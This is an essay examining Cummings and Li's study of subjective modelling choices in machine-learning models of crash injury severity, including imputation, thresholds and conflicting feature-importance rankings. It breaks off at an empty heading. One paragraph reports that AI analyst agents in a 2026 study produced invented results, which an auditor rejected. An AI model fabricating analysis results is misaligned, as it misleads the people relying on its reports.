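# Cummings and Li on subjective choices in building machine learning models

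## The study and the modelling choices it examined

Machine learning fits a computer model to past cases to make predictions about new ones. Road-safety analysts use it to search large crash databases for circumstances associated with death and serious injury. In *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models*, Cummings and Li (2021) argued that the results depend partly on who builds the model. They fitted two kinds of model to two sets of crash records, ranked the factors influencing injury in five ways for each set, and found that the rankings disagreed. They also counted twelve points at which the modeller had to make a judgment. They warned that an agency basing policy on one of these rankings could act on an irrelevant factor or overlook an important one.

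Missy Cummings is a human-factors engineer who studies how people and automated systems work together. She did the crash study with Songpo Li at Duke University, before serving as senior safety adviser to the US federal road-safety regulator from October 2021 to January 2023. She is now a professor at George Mason University, which says she was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots.

The article came out in May 2021 in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality*. It builds on Cummings and Li's longer 2019 report to the US Department of Transportation, *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology and Policy*, which sets out the models and their results in full. The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety, a university research centre with federal support, has a project page with the same title as the report, which lists a start date of March 2018 and a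 contribution of $45,000 from the centre.

The models in the study inform road policy. A highway engineer, for example, might consult a crash model before deciding whether to widen a shoulder or a median. The crashes have already happened, so the engineer has little interest in the individual predictions and wants to know which inputs contributed most to them. Modellers call an input's contribution its feature importance, and most of the disagreement in the study is about that.

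### Bias in the data and bias from the modeller

Cummings and Li distinguish two sources of error. The first, sample selection bias, comes from the data. For example, if police record nearly every crash in cities but only the bad ones on remote roads, a model fitted to their records will make rural roads look deadlier than they are, even if the modeller is careful. The second, which Cummings and Li call practitioner-induced bias, comes from the modeller's own choices of model, settings and interpretation, so it can occur even with perfect records.

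("Bias" is a slightly odd word here. It usually means a push in a consistent direction, and Cummings and Li do not demonstrate one. They demonstrate spread: people making reasonable choices get different answers from the same records.)

Psychologists already called this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and what to control for. Each option may be defensible, and each can change the result. Psychologists conventionally call a finding statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance when there is no real effect, so this threshold should keep false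 positives to 5%.

Simmons and colleagues tested how far flexibility breaks that guarantee by simulating experiments on random numbers, where any effect is false by construction. They checked how often at least one of several permissible analyses came out significant. Choosing among two outcome measures and their average produced a false positive 9.5% of the time. Combining flexibility in outcome measures, sample size, control variables and experimental conditions raised the rate to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 undergraduates and, by choosing a suitable analysis, got the false result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

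The reproducibility problem extends beyond psychology to fields including machine learning, according to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), a paper on measuring which analytical decisions matter most. The paper cites studies in which independent teams reached opposing results from the same data. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, Chen and Cummings (2023) place the 2021 article in this line of work.

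Simmons and colleagues could count errors in their psychology simulations because they had made the data and knew the truth. Nobody knows the true ranking of what makes crashes deadly, so Cummings and Li could show that their rankings conflict but could not tell from the conflict alone which ranking is wrong. The psychologist in the simulations searches until something is significant, whereas a crash modeller can have no preferred answer and still get a result that another modeller would not.

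### How a modeller builds a predictive model

For example, an invented set of crash records might have three columns: the speed limit in miles per hour, whether the driver was impaired (1 for yes, 0 for no), and whether the crash caused a severe or fatal injury (also 1 or 0). The injury column is the target variable, the outcome the model should predict. The speed limit and the driver's impairment are features, the inputs the model uses to predict it.

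The modeller first splits the crash records into training data and test data. The modeller fits the model only to the training data, so the test data give a fair measure of how it performs on new crashes. Without the split, a model could score well by reproducing the quirks of one batch of records, a fault called overfitting.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

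p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the features, and the b's are weights that the fitting procedure sets to match the training data. Suppose the result is z = −6 + 0.06 × speed limit + 1.5 × impairment. For a sober driver on a 50 mph road, z is −3 and the probability of serious injury is about 0.05. For an impaired driver on the same road, z is −1.5 and the probability is about 0.18. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and impairment multiplies the odds of serious injury by e^1.5, or about 4.5, at any speed limit. Statisticians call this multiplier an odds ratio.

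A neural network passes the features through one or more layers of hidden units, called neurons, instead of giving each feature a single number. Each neuron takes its own weighted sum of the features and applies a curved function to it, and an output unit combines the results into a probability. This lets the network represent patterns that a single weighted sum misses, such as alcohol mattering more on fast roads than on slow ones.

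Training starts from random weights. The software computes predictions for the training crashes and measures how far they fall from the recorded outcomes. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights, and repeats. Another portion of the records, the validation data, helps the modeller notice when more repetition has begun to cause overfitting. The network's flexibility makes it harder to interpret. With sixteen features and a single layer of ten hidden neurons, there are 160 weights between the features and the neurons. Ten of these belong to the speed limit, so no single weight represents its effect.

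Both kinds of model produce a probability, and someone has to turn it into a yes or a no. The decision threshold is the probability above which a crash counts as positive. Suppose the invented test set has 1,000 crashes, of which 40 were serious:

| Threshold | Crashes flagged | Serious crashes among them | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 0% | undefined |
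| 0.20 | 60 | 15 | 93.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.10 | 120 | 22 | 88.4% | 55.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 250 | 31 | 77.2% | 77.5% | 12.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all crashes that the model classifies correctly. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of serious crashes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged crashes that were serious.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model is 96% accurate but useless, because it never predicts a serious crash. Even an impaired driver on a 70 mph road gets a probability of only 0.43. This happens because one outcome is far rarer than the other, a problem called class imbalance that also affects real crash data. Lowering the threshold catches more of the serious crashes but also produces more false alarms. Cummings and Li set their threshold where the curves for accuracy and true positive rate cross, which is close to 0.05 in the invented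 example. That rule is sensible, but an analyst who thinks missing a death is worse than a false alarm would have good reason to set the threshold lower.

### The eleven choices

In the report, Cummings and Li list eleven points of subjectivity. A modeller meets them in roughly this order:

1. Which kind of model to use. Cummings and Li took logistic regression and neural networks because both are common and they differ greatly in complexity.
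2. Which features to include. A database can offer hundreds, and using them all invites overfitting. A feature that the modeller leaves out can never turn up as important, so this choice limits the possible answers in advance.
3. Whether to drop incomplete records or impute the missing values, that is, fill them in with estimates. Chen and Cummings (2025), in *To impute or not to impute*, imagine a medical dataset in which women's records have more gaps than men's. Dropping the incomplete ones would throw away mostly women, and the model's predictions for women could suffer.
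4. What significance level to require of a feature in logistic regression. Cummings and Li began with the conventional 0.05 and divided it by their sixteen features, which gives 0.0031, to allow for running so many tests at once. In their model of driver injuries, the number of lanes (p = 0.028) and lane width (p = 0.017) fail at 0.0031. Both would have passed at 0.05, and both are road-design features, the very kind the model was meant to assess.
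5. How many neurons to put in the hidden layers of the network.
6. How many rounds of adjustment to allow in training, at most.
7. Which rule should stop the training before it reaches that maximum, for example when error on the validation data no longer falls. The available rules vary with the software.
8. How to divide the records among training, validation and testing. A bigger test set measures performance more steadily but leaves fewer crashes to fit the model on.
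9. Where to set the decision threshold.
10. Where to draw the line between important and unimportant features. An analyst might keep only odds ratios above 2. In the invented model, impairment clears that bar at 4.5, while the speed limit, at 1.06 for each extra mile per hour, does not. Measure the speed limit in steps of 20 mph, though, and its odds ratio becomes 3.3.
11. What to conclude when the models disagree. Cummings, a junior engineer and a student each interpreted the same rankings for the report, and they did not draw the same conclusions.

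The evidence on these choices is uneven. Cummings and Li compared model types, tried a range of thresholds and importance cutoffs, and showed the results to readers with different experience. They also tried up to 100 neurons in the driver network instead of ten, which did not seem to change the model's performance. They report no comparison of alternative models for imputation, the data split, the iteration limit or the stopping rule, so their study identifies those choices without showing how much they matter.

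The number of subjective choices varies between accounts of the project. A short research brief from the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety lists six. Cummings (2021), in a set of slides titled *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology Design*, lists ten, leaving out missing data. The report lists eleven, and the article's abstract gives twelve. The difference matters little, because the number depends on how finely one divides the work. The iteration limit and the stopping rule could be counted as one decision. The list could also be longer. Cummings and Li counted severe and fatal injuries together as the positive outcome for drivers because deaths alone were so few, and the report's list has no separate entry for that judgment.

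Because the choices combine, two options for each of eleven decisions would make 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways of analysing the same records. The actual number would be somewhat smaller, because logistic regression involves no choice about the number of neurons. Researchers can now explore that many analyses with multiverse analysis. As *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes the method, the analyst lists the decisions, finds legitimate alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs all the rest. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied it to a published study of software projects. Nine decisions produced 3,072 analyses, six of which reproduced the original findings.

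Cummings and Li analysed each dataset in five ways, a small fraction of the many possible. They chose their methods of interpreting the neural network because those methods came up often on machine-learning discussion boards. They expected fewer analyses in ordinary practice, where a data scientist short of time would probably run only one.

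## Preparing the data and fitting the models

The driver dataset comes from the Highway Safety Information System (HSIS), a database that the US Federal Highway Administration developed to help engineers make road design decisions. Cummings and Li used it to study which elements of road design most influence serious crashes. They took records from California and Washington, which collect crash data in similar ways, and linked separate files on the crashes, the roads and the vehicles.

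### Cleaning the driver dataset

The modeller first has to decide what to predict. Cummings and Li combined severe and fatal injuries into one positive label, because deaths were few, and treated all milder outcomes as negative. A label for deaths alone would have depended less on police judgment, since officers can hardly miscode a death but have to estimate whether an injury is serious. Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) write in *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation*, a project linking Michigan police and ambulance records, that police codes such as "suspected serious" may not match what medical professionals find. If combining the two categories were a mistake, a second model fitted to deaths alone would give noticeably different weights. For example, distance from a hospital might affect whether a driver survives a crash much more than whether the crash causes a serious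 injury.

Crash researchers have no standard way to classify injuries. *Advances, challenges, and future research needs in machine learning-based crash prediction models* (Ali, Hussain and Haque, 2023) lists this inconsistency among the gaps in the field.

HSIS offered 248 features, and Cummings and Li kept 16. Eight describe the design of the road, four the environment, three the drivers and one the vehicle. That balance suits their question, but other selections would have too. Their 16 features do not include seat-belt use, for instance, which Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025) kept as one of 17 final features in *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, a study of Ohio crashes. When a modeller omits a feature, the weights of correlated features can include some of its effect. If drivers on rural roads wear belts less often, a model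 without seat-belt use will attribute some of the resulting injuries to rural roads. A modeller can check for this by adding the missing feature and seeing whether the other weights change.

(Some of the 16 columns also look odd. The recorded driver ages start at 0. The mean lane width in the non-severe crashes is about 34 feet, when a standard US highway lane is 12 feet wide, so that column may hold the width of several lanes together. The software will fit a weight to it either way.)

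Cummings and Li dropped 53,481 of the 968,371 records (5.5%) for containing invalid data or lacking more than three features. Of the remaining 914,890 crashes, 660,675 (72%) had one to three missing values, which Cummings and Li filled in. A stricter analyst could have kept only the 254,215 complete records, which would still be a large dataset. Fitting the models to those records as well would have been a good way to test whether filling in the missing values affected the results.

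Cummings and Li filled in missing values with the k-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the K records most similar to the incomplete one and uses their values to fill the gaps. They started with K at 400. Other researchers have used far smaller numbers. *Multifactorial 10-Year Prior Diagnosis Prediction Model of Dementia* set K at 3 to avoid distorting the variability of the data, and *The impact of misclassifications and outliers on imputation methods* treats 5 as a sensible default. A large K isn't necessarily wrong with 900,000 crashes, since 400 of them might all be close matches. But both of those papers fill a missing category with the most frequent value among the neighbours, and under that rule a large K can leave a minority category almost absent from the filled-in values. If 80 of the 400 nearest crashes are urban and the rest are rural, the missing entry becomes "rural", and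 similar entries do too.

Cummings and Li compared the data before and after cleaning with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They tested each feature separately for severe and non-severe crashes, and 8 of the 32 comparisons showed a significant shift. Most of these shifts are tiny, but there are so many records that almost any difference is significant. For example, left shoulder width in non-severe crashes shifted significantly even though its mean only moved from 5.2813 to 5.2831 feet.

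The urban/rural feature changed much more, with the urban share falling from 13.1% to 8.6% among severe crashes and from 23.1% to 16.5% among non-severe ones. Filling every gap with "rural" would produce drops of that size if about a third of the entries were missing. Cummings and Li do not say how they filled in missing categories, so this explanation is an inference.

Beretta and Santaniello (2016), in *Nearest neighbor imputation algorithms*, say that imputation should avoid distorting a variable's distribution. The imputation here failed that standard because it changed the distribution a lot. The damage to the model may still have been small, since the simple relationship between location and injury hardly changed. Based on the shares above, the odds that an urban crash was severe were 0.50 times those of a rural crash before cleaning and 0.48 times afterwards.

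### Scoring the driver models

Only 23,949 of the 914,890 crashes, or 2.62%, were severe or fatal, so a model that always predicts "not severe" would be 97.38% accurate. Cummings and Li set the threshold for logistic regression at 0.0234, near the point where accuracy and the true positive rate cross. At that threshold, the model classified 72.63% of all crashes correctly and identified 71.14% of the severe ones.

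They do not give the precision at that threshold, but it follows from the other numbers if both rates hold for the whole dataset. The model finds 71.14% of 23,949 severe crashes, which is about 17,000. It is right about 72.63% of all 914,890 crashes, or roughly 664,500, so about 647,400 of its correct answers must be non-severe crashes. The rest of the non-severe crashes are false alarms:

| | Flagged as severe | Not flagged |
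|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | 17,000 | 6,900 |
| Not severe | 243,500 | 647,400 |

The precision is 17,000 divided by 260,500, or about 6.5%. That is two and a half times the base rate of 2.62%, so the model does better than chance, but it raises about 14 false alarms for every severe crash it finds.

The threshold rule contains a value judgment. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on severe and non-severe crashes, so setting the threshold where accuracy equals the rate on severe crashes makes the two rates equal. Non-severe crashes outnumber severe ones by 37 to 1, so equal rates mean about 35 false alarms for each severe crash missed. An agency choosing roads for a cheap inspection might accept that ratio, but one choosing roads to rebuild probably would not.

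The neural network was about as accurate as logistic regression, at 71.84% with a threshold of 0.0259. Cummings and Li also compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and so doesn't depend on picking one. Random guessing would score about 0.026, the share of positive cases. The network scored 0.1604, higher than either figure Cummings and Li give for logistic regression, which is 0.1250 in the text and 0.1290 in a table. Logistic regression was slightly better on accuracy and the network was better on area, so the choice of measure is another decision that can change which model looks better.

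Cummings and Li read the low area for logistic regression as a sign that the model is usually right when it flags a crash but may miss many. But the arithmetic above suggests that, at their threshold, the model catches most severe crashes and nearly all of its flags are wrong.

### The pedestrian dataset

The pedestrian dataset is much smaller. It comes from the 1996 National Automotive Sampling System and covers crashes in several US cities, including Chicago, Dallas and Seattle. Cummings and Li began with 549 records and 189 possible features, found many invalid values, and ended with 310 complete records. They did not impute any values this time. They kept 16 features to make the model comparable with the driver model, not for any reason specific to pedestrians. They also changed the positive label to include only deaths, of which there were 26.

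There were 1.6 deaths per feature, while a common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten. The weight for whether the driver had been drinking shows the resulting problem. It was 24.7, which gives an odds ratio of 5.47 × 10¹⁰ and, taken literally, means that drinking multiplies the odds of a pedestrian's death by about 55 billion.

The likely cause is what statisticians call separation. Suppose only three crashes involved a drinking driver and all three pedestrians died. Raising the weight for drinking would then always improve the fit, so there would be no best value and the software would stop at some large number. The estimate here is meaningless, since its p-value of 0.53 implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 10⁻²² to 10⁴⁴.

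The neural networks were trained on even less data. Cummings and Li used 68% of the records for training, 12% for validation and 20% for testing, as they had with the driver network. For pedestrians that means about 211 training crashes, fewer than the 240 weights between the 16 features and the 15 hidden neurons. A test set of 62 crashes would contain about five deaths, whereas the same split of the driver dataset leaves nearly 4,800 severe crashes for testing. With so few pedestrian deaths, the true positive rate moves in jumps of 14 to 20 percentage points, and the point where it crosses the accuracy curve depends on a few people. Cummings and Li trained ten networks, each with different random starting weights, and the thresholds ranged from 0.0776 to 0.1924.

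They reported an accuracy of 84.84% for logistic regression and an average of 79.84% for the ten networks, and concluded that logistic regression performed better. That comparison may be unfair, because the models seem to have been scored on different numbers of cases. The accuracy for logistic regression matches 263 right out of 310, but no whole number out of 62. The first network's accuracy of 80.65% matches both 50 out of 62 and 250 out of 310, but the same network found 85.71% of the deaths, which matches 6 out of 7 and no whole number out of 26.

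Cummings and Li therefore appear to have scored logistic regression on all 310 crashes, including those they had fitted it to, and the networks on 62 crashes not used to fit them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as they do not state it in the report. If so, the test was easier for logistic regression. This matters because Cummings, when interpreting the results, gave the networks' low accuracy as one reason to trust logistic regression more. Neither model beat the 91.6% accuracy of predicting that every pedestrian survives.

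Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, logistic regression scores roughly five times as high as random guessing in both datasets. It scored 0.4254 on pedestrians, which Cummings and Li took as a sign that it works better there than on drivers. But random guessing also scores higher on pedestrians, 0.084 instead of 0.026, because deaths make up 8.39% of the pedestrian cases.

### Poor practice or subjective judgment

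A statistician could fairly object that a lot of this is not subjectivity. Fitting 16 features to 26 deaths is a known mistake that can be fixed, for example, by using fewer features or penalising large weights. If the two pedestrian models really were tested on different cases, that is also an error, not a reasonable difference in taste. More data and a competent reviewer would have removed both problems.

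Cummings and Li anticipated part of this, warning that the networks' pedestrian results were unstable because the sample was small. Their broader reply is that practitioners short of time rarely check one model against another and may apply statistical packages without understanding the assumptions. That is plausible, and it explains how bad results reach policymakers, but the resulting errors are still mistakes, not judgment calls. Mistakes and judgment calls need different treatment. A checklist can catch a model scored on its own training data, but an agency has to use judgment to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing a death.

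Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) provide better evidence in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, because they screened analyses for errors before comparing the results. They had AI agents analyse three datasets, none of them about crashes. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, handled missing values and chose a model on its own. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 analyses for faults such as invented results. The results of the 3,303 that passed still varied widely, and on one dataset they differed even in the direction of the effect. The auditor will have missed some errors, but errors could explain all of this variation only if it missed a great many.

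The driver dataset supports Cummings and Li's case better than the pedestrian dataset does. It has plenty of severe crashes, and two models fitted to it were nearly equal in accuracy. The pedestrian dataset mostly shows what happens when there isn't enough data.

### Splits and imbalance in recent crash research

Researchers who predict crash severity still split their data in many ways. In *Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes*, Anowar reports at least 23 different divisions between training and test data, citing earlier reviews. Anowar used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept the proportion of severe crashes the same in each part. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) describes the same split and uses the test set only once, so that test results cannot influence the choice of model.

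Which records the researchers keep together may matter more than the percentages in the split. *CHOIR* (2026) splits about four million records of people in crashes 60/20/20, and puts everyone from the same crash in the same part. Two people in one crash share a speed, a road and an impact. If one is in the data used to set up the model and the other is in the test data, the test partly repeats information already used to set up the model.

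Imbalance is the messier problem. Over 70% of published studies do not explicitly address it, according to the reviews Anowar cites. Those that do have several options:

- **Weighting.** The modeller makes errors on rare classes count for more during training. On 12,563 Florida crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist, Anowar found that this generally worked better than changing the mix of cases.
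- **Discarding common cases.** This balances the classes but throws away information. In Anowar's comparison it cut the macro-F1 of one leading model from 0.477 to 0.431. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes equally.)
- **Generating synthetic cases.** *Crash Severity Prediction Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) started with 81 severe crashes among 15,840 and generated artificial ones until the classes were similar in size. That takes nearly 200 artificial crashes for each real one, all of them modelled on the same 81.

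Balancing can also change what a test score means. *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (2026) uses a test set with 493 crashes at each of five severity levels, so a fifth of them are fatal. Precision on such a set will look far better than it would on crashes as they actually occur. The study does report results on unseen crashes separately from results on the training data, a distinction that seems to be missing from the pedestrian comparison.

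Reporting has improved in some places. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) gives accuracy alongside measures that count rare classes properly, and repeats its experiments with different random seeds so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. The choice of label still makes a big difference. On the same crashes, Anowar's macro-F1 was about 0.48 with three levels of injury and 0.68 after merging them into severe and non-severe, which is an easier task.

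### Automated model building

Automated machine learning lets software make some of the choices that may cause trouble when people make them. For the Ohio study, Castellani and colleagues gave a platform called JADBio about 2.3 million vehicle records and had it search 737 combinations of model, settings and feature-selection method. It trained 6,633 models on each of four random subsets of about 55,000 records.

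This removes some choices, since nobody picked the settings by hand or decided in advance which 16 features to try. But people had already merged five injury levels into two, combined the records of each vehicle's occupants, filled missing numbers with averages, and restricted the study to passenger vehicles. They also chose the measure of success and which models to compare, leaving out neural networks, one of the two model types Cummings and Li used.

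More choices came after the search. The platform selected different numbers of features on the four subsets (62, 65, 100 and 22), and Castellani and colleagues kept those selected at least three times. Requiring all four would have removed alcohol impairment. The highest-scoring model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but they chose a form of logistic regression as the final model because it performed about as well and was easier to interpret. These are sensible decisions of the kind that Cummings and Li were counting, and with automation people made them before and after the search instead of during it.

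AI agents can now take over those outer steps as well, including the subjective choices they involve. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. Nearly all the disagreement about the trend in trading volume came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Instructions can also bias agents. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning agents different personas was enough to make them report opposing conclusions from the same data.

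Gao and Xiao tried to get their agents to agree. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports shrank the spread substantially, but largely because the agents copied those reports. An agency that got the same answer from 150 such agents would have little more reason to believe it than if it had got that answer from five.

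## Deciding which features matter

Neither kind of model comes with a ranking of its features, so the analyst has to construct one. Cummings and Li constructed five for each dataset, one from logistic regression and four from neural networks:

1. Regression weight: the size of a feature's weight in the logistic regression, ignoring its sign.
2. Leave one out: the accuracy lost after removing a feature and training the network again on the other fifteen. The baseline is the average accuracy of ten networks trained on all sixteen.
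3. Shallow weight: the feature's average weight across ten networks with no hidden layer.
4. Steadiness: that average weight divided by its standard deviation across the ten networks, which favours weights that come out similar every time.
5. Combined score: steadiness multiplied by the leave-one-out loss in accuracy.

These are some of the resulting ranks. A dash means Cummings and Li gave the feature no rank, because it was not significant in the pedestrian regression or had a negligible combined score.

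| Feature | Regression weight | Leave one out | Shallow weight | Steadiness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers: vehicle type | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drivers: sobriety | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Drivers: traffic volume | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | – |
| Drivers: left shoulder width | 6 | 14 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Drivers: median width | 5 | 6 | 12 | 16 | – |
| Pedestrians: age | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
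| Pedestrians: speed limit | 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Pedestrians: driver drinking | – | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pedestrians: month | – | 3 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Vehicle type and sobriety stay near the top of the driver rankings, and age is second in every pedestrian ranking. Most other features vary widely in rank. Left shoulder width, for example, is fifth or fourteenth, depending on the method.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from about 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for identical ones. Calculated from the full driver rankings, it is 0.89 between regression weight and shallow weight, but only 0.41 to 0.55 between leave-one-out and each of the three other methods that rank every feature. For pedestrians, the correlation between leave-one-out and shallow weight is 0.19.

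### What each method measures

A network with no hidden layer takes a single weighted sum of the features, so it is effectively the same model as the logistic regression, as Cummings and Li acknowledge. If both fits used the same records and ran to completion, they should give the same weights, apart from any difference in how the software scales the features.

Median width has a weight of −1.42 in the regression, but its average weight in the shallow networks is between 0.1 and 0.2 in magnitude. The most likely explanation is that training stopped early. Recorded medians run up to 800 feet but average about 27, so nearly all crashes are near the bottom of that range and training would adjust the weight slowly. The weight would then stay close to its random starting value and vary from network to network, which would explain why it ranks last for steadiness. So part of the apparent disagreement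 between regression and neural networks is a difference between two fits of the same model.

When Cummings and Li divide each feature's weight by its standard deviation, traffic volume falls from first place to ninth. This score can rank a small, steady weight above a large, variable one. A weight of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 10, while a weight of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4, despite its much larger effect. The standard deviation reflects variation from the random starting weights, and perhaps from different random splits of the records. A significance test also discounts uncertain weights, but that uncertainty comes from having a limited number of crashes.

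Leave one out can underrate features that overlap. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give examples in which one feature is an exact copy of another. If a crash database recorded the speed limit in both miles and kilometres per hour, removing either column would not reduce accuracy, so both would look worthless, even if removing both would make the model much less accurate. Something similar may have happened with the two shoulder widths in the driver data, since accuracy rose slightly when Cummings and Li removed either one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that the method compares two different models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

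The combined score is the hardest to interpret. It multiplies a steadiness figure from networks with no hidden layer by an accuracy loss from networks with one, so it describes neither kind of network. Cummings and Li compare it to permutation methods like the one Fisher and colleagues use. Those methods shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse a single, fixed model performs, but the combined score involves no shuffling.

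A critic could say that the five rankings should not be expected to agree. Raskutti and colleagues argue that importance methods measure different things and that analysts should not treat them as interchangeable. For example, suppose lower speed limits save pedestrians only by reducing the speed at impact. In a model that includes impact speed, the speed limit would add no information, yet lowering it would still save lives. An agency would therefore be wrong to ignore the speed limit, even if a method that measures predictive value correctly ranked it last.

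Research on other explanation methods supports this objection. Krishna and colleagues compared six ways to explain individual predictions and found median rank correlations below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). That paper argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), most methods agreed closely when the task was to predict a number. Two methods that both estimate the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution across all combinations of the other features, often agreed perfectly, though not on every task.

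Some of the differences among Cummings and Li's feature rankings would remain even with perfect data and training, because the choice of which quantity to call importance is subjective. This can mislead an agency that receives a single ranking labelled "important features" without learning which quantity it measures.

Feature rankings also depend on the outcome being predicted. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* ranks features separately for each level of injury in crashes involving automated vehicles. The other party's movement contributed most to predictions of no injury or minor injury, but the ranking changed for moderate and worse injuries. The rankings from Cummings and Li's two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, because one is for severe or fatal injuries and the other is only for deaths.

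### Cutoffs and units

The analyst also has to choose a cutoff for which features count as important. In the driver regression, 11 features are statistically significant. Requiring an odds ratio above 2 (or below one half, for features that reduce the odds) leaves 8, dropping weather and the ages of the oldest and youngest drivers. The same cutoff applied to the shallow networks leaves only 4: traffic volume, section length (the length of road over which characteristics such as lane width stay the same), vehicle type and sobriety.

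The study's main question was about road design. Judging features by steadiness, Cummings and Li considered vehicle type, sobriety, light and possibly urban/rural location important, and concluded that no road-design feature was. Section length, which they class as road design, ranked fifth, so including one more feature could have changed their answer.

Odds ratios are also hard to interpret without their units. The speed limit has an odds ratio of about 2,302 in the pedestrian regression, which Cummings and Li write as "more than 2,000:1". The ratio measures how much the odds of death change, not how likely death is compared with survival. If the odds of death were 1 to 10,000 at the lowest speed limit, multiplying them by 2,302 would make them roughly 1 to 4.

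The number almost certainly covers the whole range of speed limits, from 16 to 105 km/h. The underlying weight is 7.74, and if that were the effect of a single km/h, raising the limit by 10 km/h would multiply the odds by e^77, a number with 34 digits. Cummings and Li probably rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 before fitting the model. This is an inference from the size of the weights, but the driver regression points the same way: traffic volume has a weight of −3.83, which can't be the effect of one extra car a day. On that assumption:

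- The range is 105 − 16 = 89 km/h.
- The weight per km/h is 7.74 / 89 = 0.087.
- The odds ratio per 10 km/h is e^(10 × 0.087), or about 2.4.

This is still a large effect, but it is one that an engineer could use.

The same arithmetic makes the shoulders and medians look much less important. Left shoulders in the driver data range from 0 to 80 feet, so their odds ratio of 2.39 compares a road with no left shoulder to one with an 80-foot shoulder. Ten extra feet would multiply the odds by about 1.11. For medians, which range up to 800 feet, ten extra feet would change the odds by less than 2%. Both features pass the cutoff of 2 because a few records contain extreme widths. If someone had mistyped one median as 1,600 feet, rescaling would roughly double median width's weight and move it from fifth place to second.

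Rankings by size also hide the direction of an effect. The weight for left shoulder width is positive, so the model associates wider shoulders with more severe injuries. Cummings and Li point out that earlier research generally found the opposite. An agency that saw only the ranking might widen shoulders because of the model, even though the model links wider shoulders to worse injuries.

Age consistently came second for pedestrians, but even that depends on which features Cummings and Li chose to rank. They ranked all 16 in the driver regression but only the two significant ones in the pedestrian regression. If they had ranked all the pedestrian weights by size, driver drinking would have come first, speed limit fourth and age fifth. Leaving out the drinking weight was sensible because it was very unstable, but they did not apply the same filter to the shallow networks, where drinking came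 first.

### Three readers of the same tables

A master's student, a junior machine-learning engineer and Cummings each interpreted the rankings. For drivers, the student judged three methods the most reasonable (regression weight, steadiness and the combined score) and called a feature important if it ranked in the top five on at least two of them. The important features were section length, vehicle type and sobriety. The junior engineer counted top-five places across all the methods and put the same three features in the first group, with traffic volume in a second. The engineer's numbers for vehicle type and sobriety actually belong to urban/rural location and lane width. Cummings accepted only sobriety and vehicle type, because the models were not accurate enough to support anything else.

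They differed more on pedestrians:

| Reader | Most important | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Pedestrian weight, age and motion, avoidance action, driver drinking | Not on the list |
| Junior engineer | Age | In the second group |
| Cummings | Speed limit and age | One of the two priorities |

The student now required a feature to have at least three top-five places out of five, and speed limit had only two. Cummings trusted the logistic regression more than the networks because it was more accurate and more stable, and noted that its two significant features agreed with previous studies.

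Counting how many of the five methods rank a feature in the top five can overstate the evidence for it, because the methods are not independent. Two use the same mathematical model, steadiness reuses the shallow weights, and the combined score reuses both steadiness and leave-one-out. A feature with a large, steady shallow weight can therefore rank in the top five under several methods because of the same piece of evidence.

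Cummings's approach avoids that problem and is probably the best of the three, but analysts who trust a result because it agrees with earlier studies will rarely use the model to correct those studies when they are wrong.

This exercise shows that interpretations can vary, but it had only three readers, one of whom co-wrote the study, so it does not measure how much they usually do. The readers differed in more than experience, so the exercise cannot show that experience caused their interpretations to differ. A proper test would give the same tables to many analysts at each level of experience, without telling them what the study was about.

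### The same pedestrians with two more features

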